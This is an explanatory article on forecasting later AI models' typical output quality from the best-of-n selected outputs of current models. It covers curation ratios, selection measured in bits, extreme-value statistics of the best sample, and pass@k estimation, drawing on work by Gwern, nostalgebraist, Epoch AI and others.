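# Forecasting the quality of later AI models from the best selected outputs of present ones

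## What the forecast claims and where the idea came from

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce text, images, program code or other material. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, builds its text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. Two runs on the same prompt may therefore differ from the first word and have little in common by the tenth line. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) calls such models "multiverse generators".

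Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole output. For a prompt x and an output y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model and a prompt together therefore define a probability distribution over possible outputs, good and bad, and repeated sampling turns up both.

Suppose someone asks a model 100 times for a poem about a lighthouse. Most of the poems are passable, some lose the metre or drift off the subject, and perhaps two or three are good. Each poem is a sample. The typical output is what a single request yields without any selection, and its quality is the mean or median over many samples. Reading all 100 poems and keeping the best one is best-of-n sampling, with n = 100.

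The selector is whatever chooses the best output. In the example it is a person, but it can also be a quality classifier or a verifier. A quality classifier is a second model that scores outputs, and researchers call it a reward model if it learned from human preferences. A verifier judges correctness, as a test suite does for code and a proof checker does for mathematics. When answers are either right or wrong, researchers usually report pass@k, which *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) defines as the expected pass rate when a model gets k attempts at each problem and needs only one success. This is the same as best-of-k with a selector that never errs.

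The forecast treats the poem that the reader kept as a preview. At some point a developer trains a successor, a later model that may be larger, further trained or newly designed. The claim is that the quality of the best of n outputs from today's model approximates the typical output of that successor. What now takes 100 attempts and a patient reader will then come on the first attempt. If q measures quality and y₁ to yₙ are samples from today's model, the forecast for the successor is

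typical q of the successor ≈ typical value of max(q(y₁), …, q(yₙ)),

provided that the selector really finds the maximum. This is a different problem from the one in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling*, which concerns how the same model would fare with more attempts.

The claim is meaningless until someone fixes n, the number of samples drawn from the older model. A model that gives an excellent poem any chance will eventually produce it, so for almost any successor one can find, in retrospect, an n at which the older model's best output was just as good. This matching n is worth knowing, but its existence does not confirm the claim. For the forecast to be testable, the forecaster has to name the prompts, the selector, n and the successor beforehand.

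### Minimum, estimate or ceiling

Even with all of that settled, people can mean three things by the forecast, and different evidence would sink each.

The cautious reading treats the selected output as a minimum, which the successor will typically match and possibly far exceed. The reasoning is that an output which appears even once shows that the model has the ability, and further training only has to make it more frequent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) contains a probabilistic form of this argument, that if today's models can find a solution at all, tomorrow's are more likely to find it reliably. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best single run by any model had solved 29% of them, but when Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, pooled 127 runs of various models, it found that 57% of the problems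 had been solved at least once. The argument only works for problems that are hard to guess, because 100 random guesses per question on a test with four options would include the right answer to practically every question.

The minimum version is wrong if the successor's typical output falls short of the older model's selected output. To be testable, the forecast must name or at least describe the successor, because someone who predicts only that "some later model" will reach that level can always wait for another one.

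As a point estimate, the forecast can be wrong by being too high or too low. Suppose the best of 100 outputs scores 70 out of 100 and the forecaster allows a margin of five points. A successor that typically scores 60 refutes the estimate, and so does one that typically scores 90. A planner would most like to have this version of the forecast, but it is also the hardest to justify, because the best of ten outputs and the best of 1,000 give different estimates from the same model. The right number of samples for a given successor can't be determined from the samples, so the forecaster needs a separate rule that links the number of samples to the size of the improvement in the model.

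In the ceiling version of the forecast, the successor's typical output will be no better than the selected one, on the theory that later training mostly makes reliable what the earlier model could already do occasionally. A successor whose first attempt was better than all n of the earlier model's samples would refute this version, and there is reason to expect such cases. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* criticises forecasting from present abilities, since scaling and better algorithms had brought abilities by 2025 that a naive extrapolation would have missed. The criticism also applies to forecasts from best-of-n outputs, though less strongly than to forecasts from typical ones, because repeated sampling shows more of what a model can do.

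Some people make a stronger claim, that a successor will do nothing the earlier model could not have done with any number of samples. This is almost impossible to test. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The chance of a full solution is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand, so it takes 709 samples to have an even chance of seeing one. The study ran GPT-5 32 times, and 32 failures on such a problem would be weak evidence that the model could not solve it. The study also estimated that the models of October 2025 would together level off below 70%, however often they ran, but that limit applies to those models and not to their successors. Epoch AI proposed a better test for successors, which is to check whether any earlier run had solved the problems on which they improve. If the gains come only from problems that had been solved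 before, training has improved reliability. Gains on problems that no model had ever solved would be evidence against the claim.

### From poetry to forecasting

In 2020 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who was generating poems with OpenAI's GPT-2 and then GPT-3, described progress between the models as a fall in the number of samples one had to read to find one worth showing, from dozens to a handful. This compared two existing models, but the same reasoning can be used to forecast the quality of a later one. If each new model cuts the number of samples needed tenfold, then a poem of the quality today's model produces one time in ten will be ordinary for the next model.

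By 2022 at least one forecast used selected outputs. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt predicted the best published score on MATH, a set of hard high-school mathematics problems, as of June 2023. Minerva, a Google model, then held the record. On at least 68% of the problems, its middle-sized version produced at least one correct answer with correct reasoning in 256 samples, 40 percentage points more than with one attempt. Steinhardt took this gap as room for improvement, some of which would need only a better way of selecting answers the model already produced. This was one of several considerations behind the median forecast of 73%. The existing record of 50.3% already relied on a majority vote over many samples, so the target was not strictly a typical output, and the forecast mixes better selection with better models.

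Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) stated the idea in general form a year later in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI. They studied how far extra computation at inference, when a trained model runs, can replace computation during training. One technique they considered was sampling repeatedly and keeping the best output. They concluded that on some tasks a current model with enough extra inference could match a model larger than any in existence, and that evaluators could use this to anticipate capabilities that would later be available at scale. Their reasoning was partly economic. A company that serves millions of users wants each answer to be cheap, so the expensive, heavily sampled version of a capability is available first, to a few users. The report also gave rough estimates of how much inference computation can replace a given amount of training computation,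 which a point estimate requires.

No published study appears to test the whole claim by fixing one model's best-of-n output in advance and then comparing it with a named successor's typical output. The nearest is by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They trained a series of language models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tried to predict the largest from the others. On hard tasks the small models score zero in an ordinary test. Hu and colleagues therefore sampled each problem until the model had passed it once or twice, with a limit of around 100,000 samples, and estimated the success rate as passes divided by samples. Success rates in the region of one in 100,000 became visible, and they rose steadily with size. If N is the number of parameters, the rates followed

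success rate ≈ exp(−cN^−α),

where c and α are constants to fit. Taking the logarithm twice turns this into a straight line that one can extend to a larger model.

For one set of programming problems, the extended line gave the 2.4-billion-parameter model a success rate of 0.05987 on a single sample. The measured rate was 0.05990, but this was the best of four predictions. On a task of naming films from emoji, the same method gave 0.0031, about 19% above the measured 0.0026. The study supports the premise that rare successes in weak models carry information about stronger ones. It does not test the forecast, because the prediction came from a trend across several sibling models with the same design and training data, whereas a selection forecast uses only one model. With a success rate of about 6%, the larger model's typical attempt still failed.

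### Why a loss curve is not enough

Forecasters have a use for this method because loss, the standard measure of progress, does not give them the information they want. Loss measures how badly, on average, a model predicts the next token of text that it did not see in training. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.) Loss does fall along a smooth curve as models and their training data grow, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text.

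It is hard to predict how a given fall in loss will change the poems or programs a model writes. Gwern raised the problem in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, noting that the curves were clean but nobody knew which abilities each further fall would bring. Six years later, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave figures for the company's own models. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make productive use of written-out reasoning, and major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity came below 0.8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote the piece, added that it had not been at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, in a remark thezvi quotes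 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Attempts to predict task performance from loss have been only moderately successful. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on 18 of them. On the rest, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. This result can be used to match existing models, but not to predict what a model with a lower loss than any so far will be able to do.

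Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to figures from Kaplan that the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on a combined index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

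A reader can judge a selected output directly, because it is already a poem or a program. If the samples come from a fully trained model, they also reflect any reinforcement learning that model has had.

### A level without a date

Best-of-n sampling indicates a level of quality but not when a successor will reach it. Trend forecasts predict a score for a future date but don't show what a model with that score would produce. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for example, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of leading models, plotted against an input such as release date or training computation.

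Predicting when later models will typically match a selected output requires an assumption about the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on a common scale, found that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If selection raises a model's output by one unit, its successors would typically reach that level in about 22 months at this pace, or 11 months at double the pace.

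The difference matters because the pace has been changing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's November 2026 post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

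Steinhardt's forecast estimated the possible improvement and its timing separately. The 256 samples showed how much better Minerva's answers could get with perfect selection, but had no bearing on the June 2023 date. To forecast the score for that date, Steinhardt started with the past rate of progress on MATH, about 2.9 percentage points a month, which would have led to 85%. Steinhardt then guessed that progress would slow to 60% of that rate, which gave a forecast of 71%.

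## Measuring how much selection an output needs

Steinhardt could express the effect of 256 attempts as a percentage because an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. Poems have no answer key, so someone has to read the samples, decide which are good enough and count them.

The usual measure is the curation ratio, the number of outputs worth keeping divided by the number generated. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, describes measuring it by setting a quality threshold, drawing samples, and discarding those that fall below the threshold. Someone who keeps 2 poems out of 100 has a curation ratio of 1 in 50. The ratio also estimates the chance that any single sample will pass.

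The post credits the idea to Gwern and quotes Gwern's figures from 2020. With the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), Gwern typically read a few hundred poems to find a good one. With the largest (1.5 billion), it took 50 to 100. With GPT-3, it took about five, and perhaps as few as three, once Gwern had found a prompt that worked. Gwern summarized the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, a 20-fold improvement.

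These are one reader's estimates from memory, and the model wasn't the only difference between them. Gwern had trained GPT-2 further on poetry but only prompted GPT-3, so a like-for-like comparison might have shown a bigger improvement. The standard for choosing poems may also have changed, since Gwern read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems for each one chosen for a crowdsourcing experiment, while the GPT-3 figure refers to poems worth showing off.

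Even a careful count gives an imprecise rate when good outputs are rare. A reader who finds one good poem in 100 can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 18. Finding ten in 1,000 gives the same ratio but narrows the range to between about 1 in 210 and 1 in 55.

### Counting selection in bits

A second way to state the amount of selection is in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one sample out of two takes one bit, one out of four takes two, and in general

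selection bits = log₂ n,

where n is the number of samples from which someone chose one. Gwern's figures then look like this, taking "a few hundred" as 300:

| Model | Poems read per good one | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | about 300 | 8.2 |
| GPT-2, largest | 50 to 100 | 5.6 to 6.6 |
| GPT-3 | 3 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.3 |

Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 reduces the selection needed by 6.6 − 2.3 = 4.3 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 20, Gwern's factor of improvement. Using the ends of the ranges, the reduction could be as small as 3.3 bits (from 50 poems to 5) or as large as 5.1 bits (from 100 to 3), a factor of between 10 and 33.

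Bits are useful because they add up when someone selects in stages. According to nostalgebraist, janus, a pseudonymous researcher who experimented widely with GPT-3, took Gwern's measure further. janus also built Loom, a program that shows a model's alternative continuations as a tree and lets the user pick a branch to continue from. janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling", according to *the compleat cybornaut*, an introduction to steering language models by hand. (Rejection sampling means drawing samples and discarding those that fail some test.) Participants in AI Safety Camp, a 2023 research programme, would generate five to ten continuations near the start of a text and fewer than three later on.

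A user who picks one of eight openings and then chooses between two continuations five times has made 3 + 5 = 8 bits of selection. That is as much as choosing one complete text out of 256, yet the user has read only 18 short passages. If the finished text is used as a forecast, n is nearer to 256 than to 18. A forecaster who hears that the text's maker "hardly had to choose" can therefore underestimate n by a factor of ten or more.

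The stages also affect one another. The model continues from whatever text the user keeps, so a good opening makes good continuations more likely, and later choices may need fewer bits. Mistakes have the opposite effect because, as janus pointed out in a reply to nostalgebraist, a model like GPT-3 cannot correct an earlier error and continues as if it were established fact.

A comparison between models has to hold output length constant. If a task requires 100 acceptable tokens and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per token, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the selection needed falls from 15.2 bits to 1.4. On a task of ten tokens, the same improvement reduces it by only 1.4 bits, from 1.5 to 0.1. A claim such as "each new model needs a tenth of the samples" can therefore be true for short poems but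 badly wrong for long ones.

### Defects and wishes

Gwern returned to this arithmetic in the essay *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, arguing that so much AI-made illustration feels empty because its makers put almost nothing into it. Someone who types one to three words and takes the first image adds fewer than 10 bits. For contrast, Gwern itemised the choices behind one illustration, a staring eye in a jar, made with the image generator Midjourney for the error page of Gwern's website.

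| Choice | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, from over 9,000 earlier ratings of images | 13 |
| A style reference | 9 |
| A text prompt of about eight words | 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images | 20 |
| Erasing and redoing about a ninth of the picture | 2.1 |
| Choosing one of two ways to enlarge it | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

The sums are rough. For instance, the style reference was one of fewer than 1,000, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is closer to 10 than to 9. Gwern treats all the figures as upper limits anyway, because many of the choices were predictable.

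Only the 20 bits for picking among images are selection in the sense of best-of-n sampling, and that figure assumes that each round starts from the winner of the last. In that case, ten rounds of best-of-four amount to picking one image in a million. If the ten sets of four were unrelated, picking one image from all 40 would be 5.3 bits of selection. Anyone who reports an amount of selection needs to say which procedure was used.

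The reasons a user rejected the other images matter most for a forecast. Gwern estimated that selection, repairs and enlargement took about 25 bits, and that a better model could make many of them unnecessary, because a lot of the rejected images were malformed, incoherent or irrelevant. Gwern attributed a quarter of a bit to badly mangled hands, which corresponds to throwing away about one image in six. A model that draws hands properly removes the need for that selection for every user.

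Other bits of selection reflected what Gwern wanted. Gwern meant the eye in the jar to recall the homunculus from *Fullmetal Alchemist*, a creature that escapes from its makers, as a comment on researchers who build an artificial mind. Nothing in the generator's input explained this, so even a flawless image model would have been no more likely to produce that picture than thousands of other competent ones. Gwern calculated that a perfect model offering four images at a time might still need up to 30 rounds of choices to arrive at the exact image from scratch.

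The two kinds of selection separate neatly if a is the share of samples without defects and b is the share of those that also suit the user. The chance that a sample passes on both counts is a × b, so

total bits = log₂(1/a) + log₂(1/b).

A user might keep only one image in 100 because one in ten is free of defects and one in ten of those has the right idea. Each requirement takes 3.3 bits of selection, for a total of 6.6. A successor that never produces a defective image removes the need for the first 3.3 bits, but the user still has to look through ten images to find one with the right idea. A forecast that the successor's typical output would be as satisfying as the present model's best of 100 would therefore fail, even though the successor had eliminated defects.

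A model can learn what a user wants, though. Once a user has rated enough images, personalisation supplies information that would otherwise take many rounds of choosing, and it takes no further effort on later pictures. Gwern thought that a model with access to the whole website might have worked out the idea for the illustration. A successor that knows more about its user can therefore save bits of selection that a merely more skilful one can't. Predicting this saving requires a forecast of what people will tell their models, and samples from the older model don't help with that.

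In some intermediate cases, the user stated the wish but the model didn't follow it. In October 2023 Gwern used an earlier version of Midjourney to illustrate a reading of Gene Wolfe's story "Suzanne Delage" as a hidden vampire tale. The essay's example prompt is for children skating on a frozen pond. Almost all the images were unusable because the model was bad at following complicated instructions, and even in the one Gwern accepted, it is unclear whether the children are skating. The bits of selection used here should be counted with those used to avoid defects, because a model that followed instructions better would need fewer of them.

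A forecaster can distinguish selection for quality from selection for the user's particular wishes by asking judges who see the prompt but don't know what the user had in mind. If they also prefer the selected image to a random one, the selection improved something that a successor could learn to provide. If they prefer it only to the malformed images and are indifferent among the sound ones, the remaining bits of selection reflected the user's wishes.

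### Different failures behind the same ratio

A curation ratio counts all rejected outputs equally, whatever is wrong with them. Nostalgebraist's post mainly objects that this leaves out much of what matters. A score of 50% on a mathematics test with no partial credit amounts to a curation ratio of 1 in 2, but students can get that score in at least five ways. One student knows the methods for half of the questions and can't do the others. Another could do all of them but gets tired or distracted. A third slips on half of them at random, for no reason anyone can find. A fourth depends on the wording, and solves a problem that says "find X" but fails the same problem when it says "solve for X". A fifth is playing the part of a student of some particular ability and, after one mistake, keeps repeating it to stay in character.

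A person's score is informative because examiners can assume that people mostly fail in the first two ways. Language models, nostalgebraist argued, constantly fail in the other three, and continue to do so as their ratios improve. One example is a GPT-3 sample that begins as an accurate encyclopedia article on a Harry Potter film. In its plot summary, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, and the sample ends as a cheerful film review. In nostalgebraist's experience, larger models went on for longer before failing like this, but the collapse was just as complete.

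The evidence for this was an impression of models up to GPT-3 from someone who had read tens of thousands of samples. When they published the draft, they said they no longer endorsed all of it. janus agreed that such mistakes were common but expected them to become easier to deal with as models grew. janus also noted that OpenAI's instruction-trained models already carried out one-line requests quite reliably, while models without that training responded chaotically.

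The statistical part of the objection holds for any model, and it matters for forecasting because models with the same curation ratio can differ greatly in their best-of-ten outputs. Suppose three models each score 50% on a single attempt. The first makes errors at random, so with ten attempts per question it gets at least one right answer 99.9% of the time. The second can answer only half of the questions, so it will still score 50% after 1,000 attempts. The third fails because of how some questions are worded, so it gains nothing from more samples of the same prompt but a great deal from a rephrased one.

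Counting correct answers separately for each prompt shows differences that a pooled count hides. Suppose two models each answer 20 questions ten times, and both are right about half the time overall. A model with gaps in its knowledge gets all ten answers right on half of the questions and none on the rest, while a model that makes random mistakes gets around five right on most of them. The separate counts show whether drawing more samples would help, but not why a model fails.

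A pooled ratio is still a fair measure of how much a person has to read to get something usable from a given model with a given prompt, which was its purpose for Gwern, who was doing the reading. It is a poor measure of typical quality because it doesn't reflect how bad the rejected outputs are. Two models may each produce one good poem in five, even if the other four are competent verse from one model and gibberish from the other.

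### Finding the matching n

A curation ratio sets one model against a fixed threshold. The forecast compares two models, so it calls for the matching n instead. If Q(n) is the average quality of the earlier model's best-of-n output and T the later model's typical quality,

matching n = the smallest n for which Q(n) ≥ T.

Gwern's figures allow a rough estimate of how many GPT-2 poems are needed to match one GPT-3 poem, where the standard is a poem worth showing. If one GPT-2 poem in 100 meets that standard, the chance of at least one among n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches GPT-3's 20% at about n = 22. A different standard could give a different n, so the number means little unless the standard is stated. For example, if one GPT-2 poem in ten were at least as good as the median GPT-3 poem, the best of seven would equal or beat that median more often than not.

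A measurement that others could rely on might go as follows.

1. The experimenters fix the prompts, the length of the outputs, the selector and the values of n before they see any results. They need many prompts, because outputs for one prompt say little about another.
2. They use the same wording for both models, or else allow each model the same number of attempts at improving its prompts, on practice tasks that they don't use again. Settings that control randomness get the same treatment.
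3. For every prompt they draw a large pool from the earlier model, say 1,000 samples, and a few dozen from the later model, which they leave unselected.
4. They take random groups of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 from the pool, and the selector keeps one output from each group.
5. Judges who had no part in the selector or its training compare each of these with a random output from the later model. They see the pair in random order and don't know which model wrote which.
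6. The experimenters plot how often the earlier model wins against n. The matching n is where the curve crosses 50%. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the prompts gives the error bars.

The judges have to be independent of the selector because a larger pool offers more chances to find an output that the selector overrates. If the selector also did the judging, those mistakes would count as quality. The groups of one are a baseline that shows how far behind the earlier model is without selection.

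A whole curve is better than a single comparison because n is hard to estimate precisely. If each doubling of n raises the earlier model's share of wins by four percentage points, a four-point error in the judging doubles or halves the estimate, so a matching n of 60 could as easily be 30 or 120. If the curve is still below 50% at the largest group, the result is "more than 256". Extrapolating to the crossing would assume that more samples keep helping, which is untrue of a model that lacks the necessary knowledge.

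The easiest mistake to make is probably treating the two models unequally. nostalgebraist asked what the smallest GPT-2 might have done if people had worked as hard on its prompts as they did on GPT-3's, and guessed not much, but noted that nobody could be sure without trying. Extra work on the newer model's prompts biases the matching n upward, and long familiarity with the older model biases it downward.

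Gwern warned in 2020 that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, the cause was often a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, and that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but never that it lacks it. Changing the prompt can improve results more than open cherry-picking does. janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers and got 28% right with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% with a prompt laid out like Python documentation, with no examples. Keeping the best of four answers to the plain description, with a perfect selector, would have raised 28% to 73% at most. A team that compared an older model on the first prompt with a newer one on the third would find a matching n of at least five, even if the two models were identical.

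The number of samples needed also depends on how they are drawn. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) examined mathematics problems that a model had failed in all six random samples. Six deterministic runs, which involve no random choice of tokens, solved between 10% and 29% of them. In most of the settings tested, replacing one ordinary sample with a deterministic run that had an altered internal state also solved more problems with the same number of runs. An older model sampled this way would need fewer runs to match its successor, so the n at which the two models match applies only to the sampling method used to find it.

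## How the best output improves as more samples are drawn

The number of samples an older model needs to match a later one depends partly on whether quality varies by degree or an output is either right or wrong. The two cases need different mathematics. The calculations below assume a selector that always picks the best output, so they give an upper limit on what a real selector could achieve.

### Graded quality

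Suppose that a model's poems for one prompt have scores that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (About two thirds of the poems then score within one standard deviation of the mean.) The best of n poems scores below x only if all n of them do, so

P(best of n ≤ x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)ⁿ,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

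The best of n samples usually lies near the level that only one sample in n exceeds. Far above the mean, the share of samples beyond z standard deviations shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives z²/2 = ln n, and therefore

expected best of n ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln n).

The ratio of the true gain to this approximation tends to 1 as n grows, a standard result that *First Finish Search* (2025) uses. The ratio converges slowly, so the approximation is too high at practical values of n. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) includes the next term, which subtracts (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)) from the square root. For n = 100, this lowers the estimate from 3.03 to 2.37, slightly below the true average of 2.51.

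| Samples n | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | √(2 ln n) | Best poem, if the mean is 50 and σ is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 89 |

Anyone can check the first two rows with the short program in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), since the expected maximum is half the expected range. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is within 0.01 of the expected maximum in all four rows.

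The first ten samples raise the expected score by 15 points, and the last 9,000 raise it by six. For large n, the gain grows approximately as √(2 ln n), which is about 1.18 times the square root of the number of selection bits (log₂ n). Doubling the bits therefore requires squaring the number of samples but multiplies the gain by only about 1.4.

A forecaster has more use for the reverse calculation, which gives the number of poems, n, the older model must write for its best to match the successor's typical poem. If the successor's typical poem is one standard deviation better than the older model's, n is 4. It is about 27 at two standard deviations, 450 at three, 18,000 at four and two million at five. The best of 100 poems is therefore about two and a half standard deviations better than the older model's typical poem, and reading another 9,900 adds only 1.3 more.

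The best score in a single batch also depends partly on luck. The standard deviation of the best of 100 samples is about 0.43σ by Balakrishnan and colleagues' approximation, so in the example one batch might have a best score of 71 and the next 79. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise.

The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of scores among outputs for the same prompt, because the selector chooses only among those. Scores pooled over a whole test vary more, since some prompts are easier than others. If differences between prompts account for half of the variance, a pooled σ of 10 corresponds to about 7.1 within each prompt, and the best of 100 outputs gains 18 points over the average instead of 25.

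### Heavier and bounded tails

The best score in a large sample depends almost entirely on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, and real scores need not follow a bell curve. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews a classical theorem about the maximum of many independent draws. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution is one of three types: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. Normal and exponential scores lead to Gumbel. Power-law tails, in which extreme scores are much more common, lead to Fréchet, and scores spread evenly up to a fixed limit lead to Weibull.

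The next table gives the expected best score for four distributions, in standard deviations above each one's mean. In the power-law column, the chance of exceeding a score x falls in proportion to 1/x³.

| Samples n | Uniform (upper limit) | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
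| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 32.0 |

At n = 10 the four differ by only half a standard deviation, so a small experiment can barely distinguish them. At n = 10,000 the largest is 18 times the smallest. A forecast that extends the curve from best-of-ten quality by assuming a normal tail could be far too high or far too low.

The best score can stop rising because the scale has a maximum. If judges mark poems out of ten and several already score ten, further samples cannot raise the best mark even if the poems get better. Asking judges which of two poems is better avoids this limit, but the best poem has to be compared with the later model's poems. Against one more random poem from the same model, the best of n wins with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 poems is equally likely to be the best. Ties aside, this is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100 however the poems' quality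 is distributed, so the win rate doesn't measure how much better the best poem is.

### Right-or-wrong tasks

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, and tested it on 164 short programming problems written by hand. They print three of the problems, which Codex solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first, and would solve the second 84% of the time and the third 5% of the time. It would need 139 attempts to have an even chance of solving the third.

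The average of p over such problems does not determine how a score rises with more samples, as with the three models that each scored 50% on a single attempt. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. If its success rate had been 0.288 on every problem, it would have solved 97% of them with ten samples each, but it solved only 70.2% with 100.

An artificial example shows how large the effect can be. Two models both score 5% on a single attempt, but one has a 5% chance of solving every task, while the other has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

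| Attempts k | p = 0.05 on every task | p = 0.1 on half, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Extra attempts don't raise the score on tasks that the model has already solved or can't solve at all. For a given average success rate p, pass@k is therefore highest when all tasks are equally difficult for the model. To match a successor that typically scores 60%, the first model needs 18 samples per task, while the second can't reach that score with any number of samples.

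To measure pass@k directly, an experimenter could draw k samples for each problem and record whether any was correct, but that gives a single yes or no per problem and a noisy average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c correct ones. Their estimate for each problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct sample. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

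Suppose one of ten samples is correct and k is 5. Half of the possible groups of five include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ would give 41%. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because its estimates are too low on average, while the counting method is unbiased.

The same idea works for graded scores. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an estimator that averages the best score over every group of k samples. If three poems score 40, 50 and 70, the best scores in the three pairs are 50, 70 and 70, so the estimate for best-of-two is 63.3.

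The improvement also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because variety helps more when there are many attempts. A curve measured at a single temperature therefore understates the quality of either the model's typical output or its best one.

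When k is very large, a model is more likely to reach a right answer by accident through bad reasoning, and pass@k counts this as a success if only the final answer is checked. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 partly for this reason.

### Why averages follow a power law

The best-known measurements of these curves come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks and measured coverage (also called pass@k), the share of problems that at least one sample solved. On MATH problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with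 one sample to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

All of these models are now old, but later researchers still test their predictions on the 10,000-sample records. Most of the curves roughly followed the formula

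pass@k ≈ exp(−ak^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. When pass@k is close to 1, this means that the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of k.

The slow fall in the average failure rate was puzzling because, on any single problem, the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this exponential fall on individual problems in Brown and colleagues' data. They traced the slower fall in the average to a small number of extremely hard problems.

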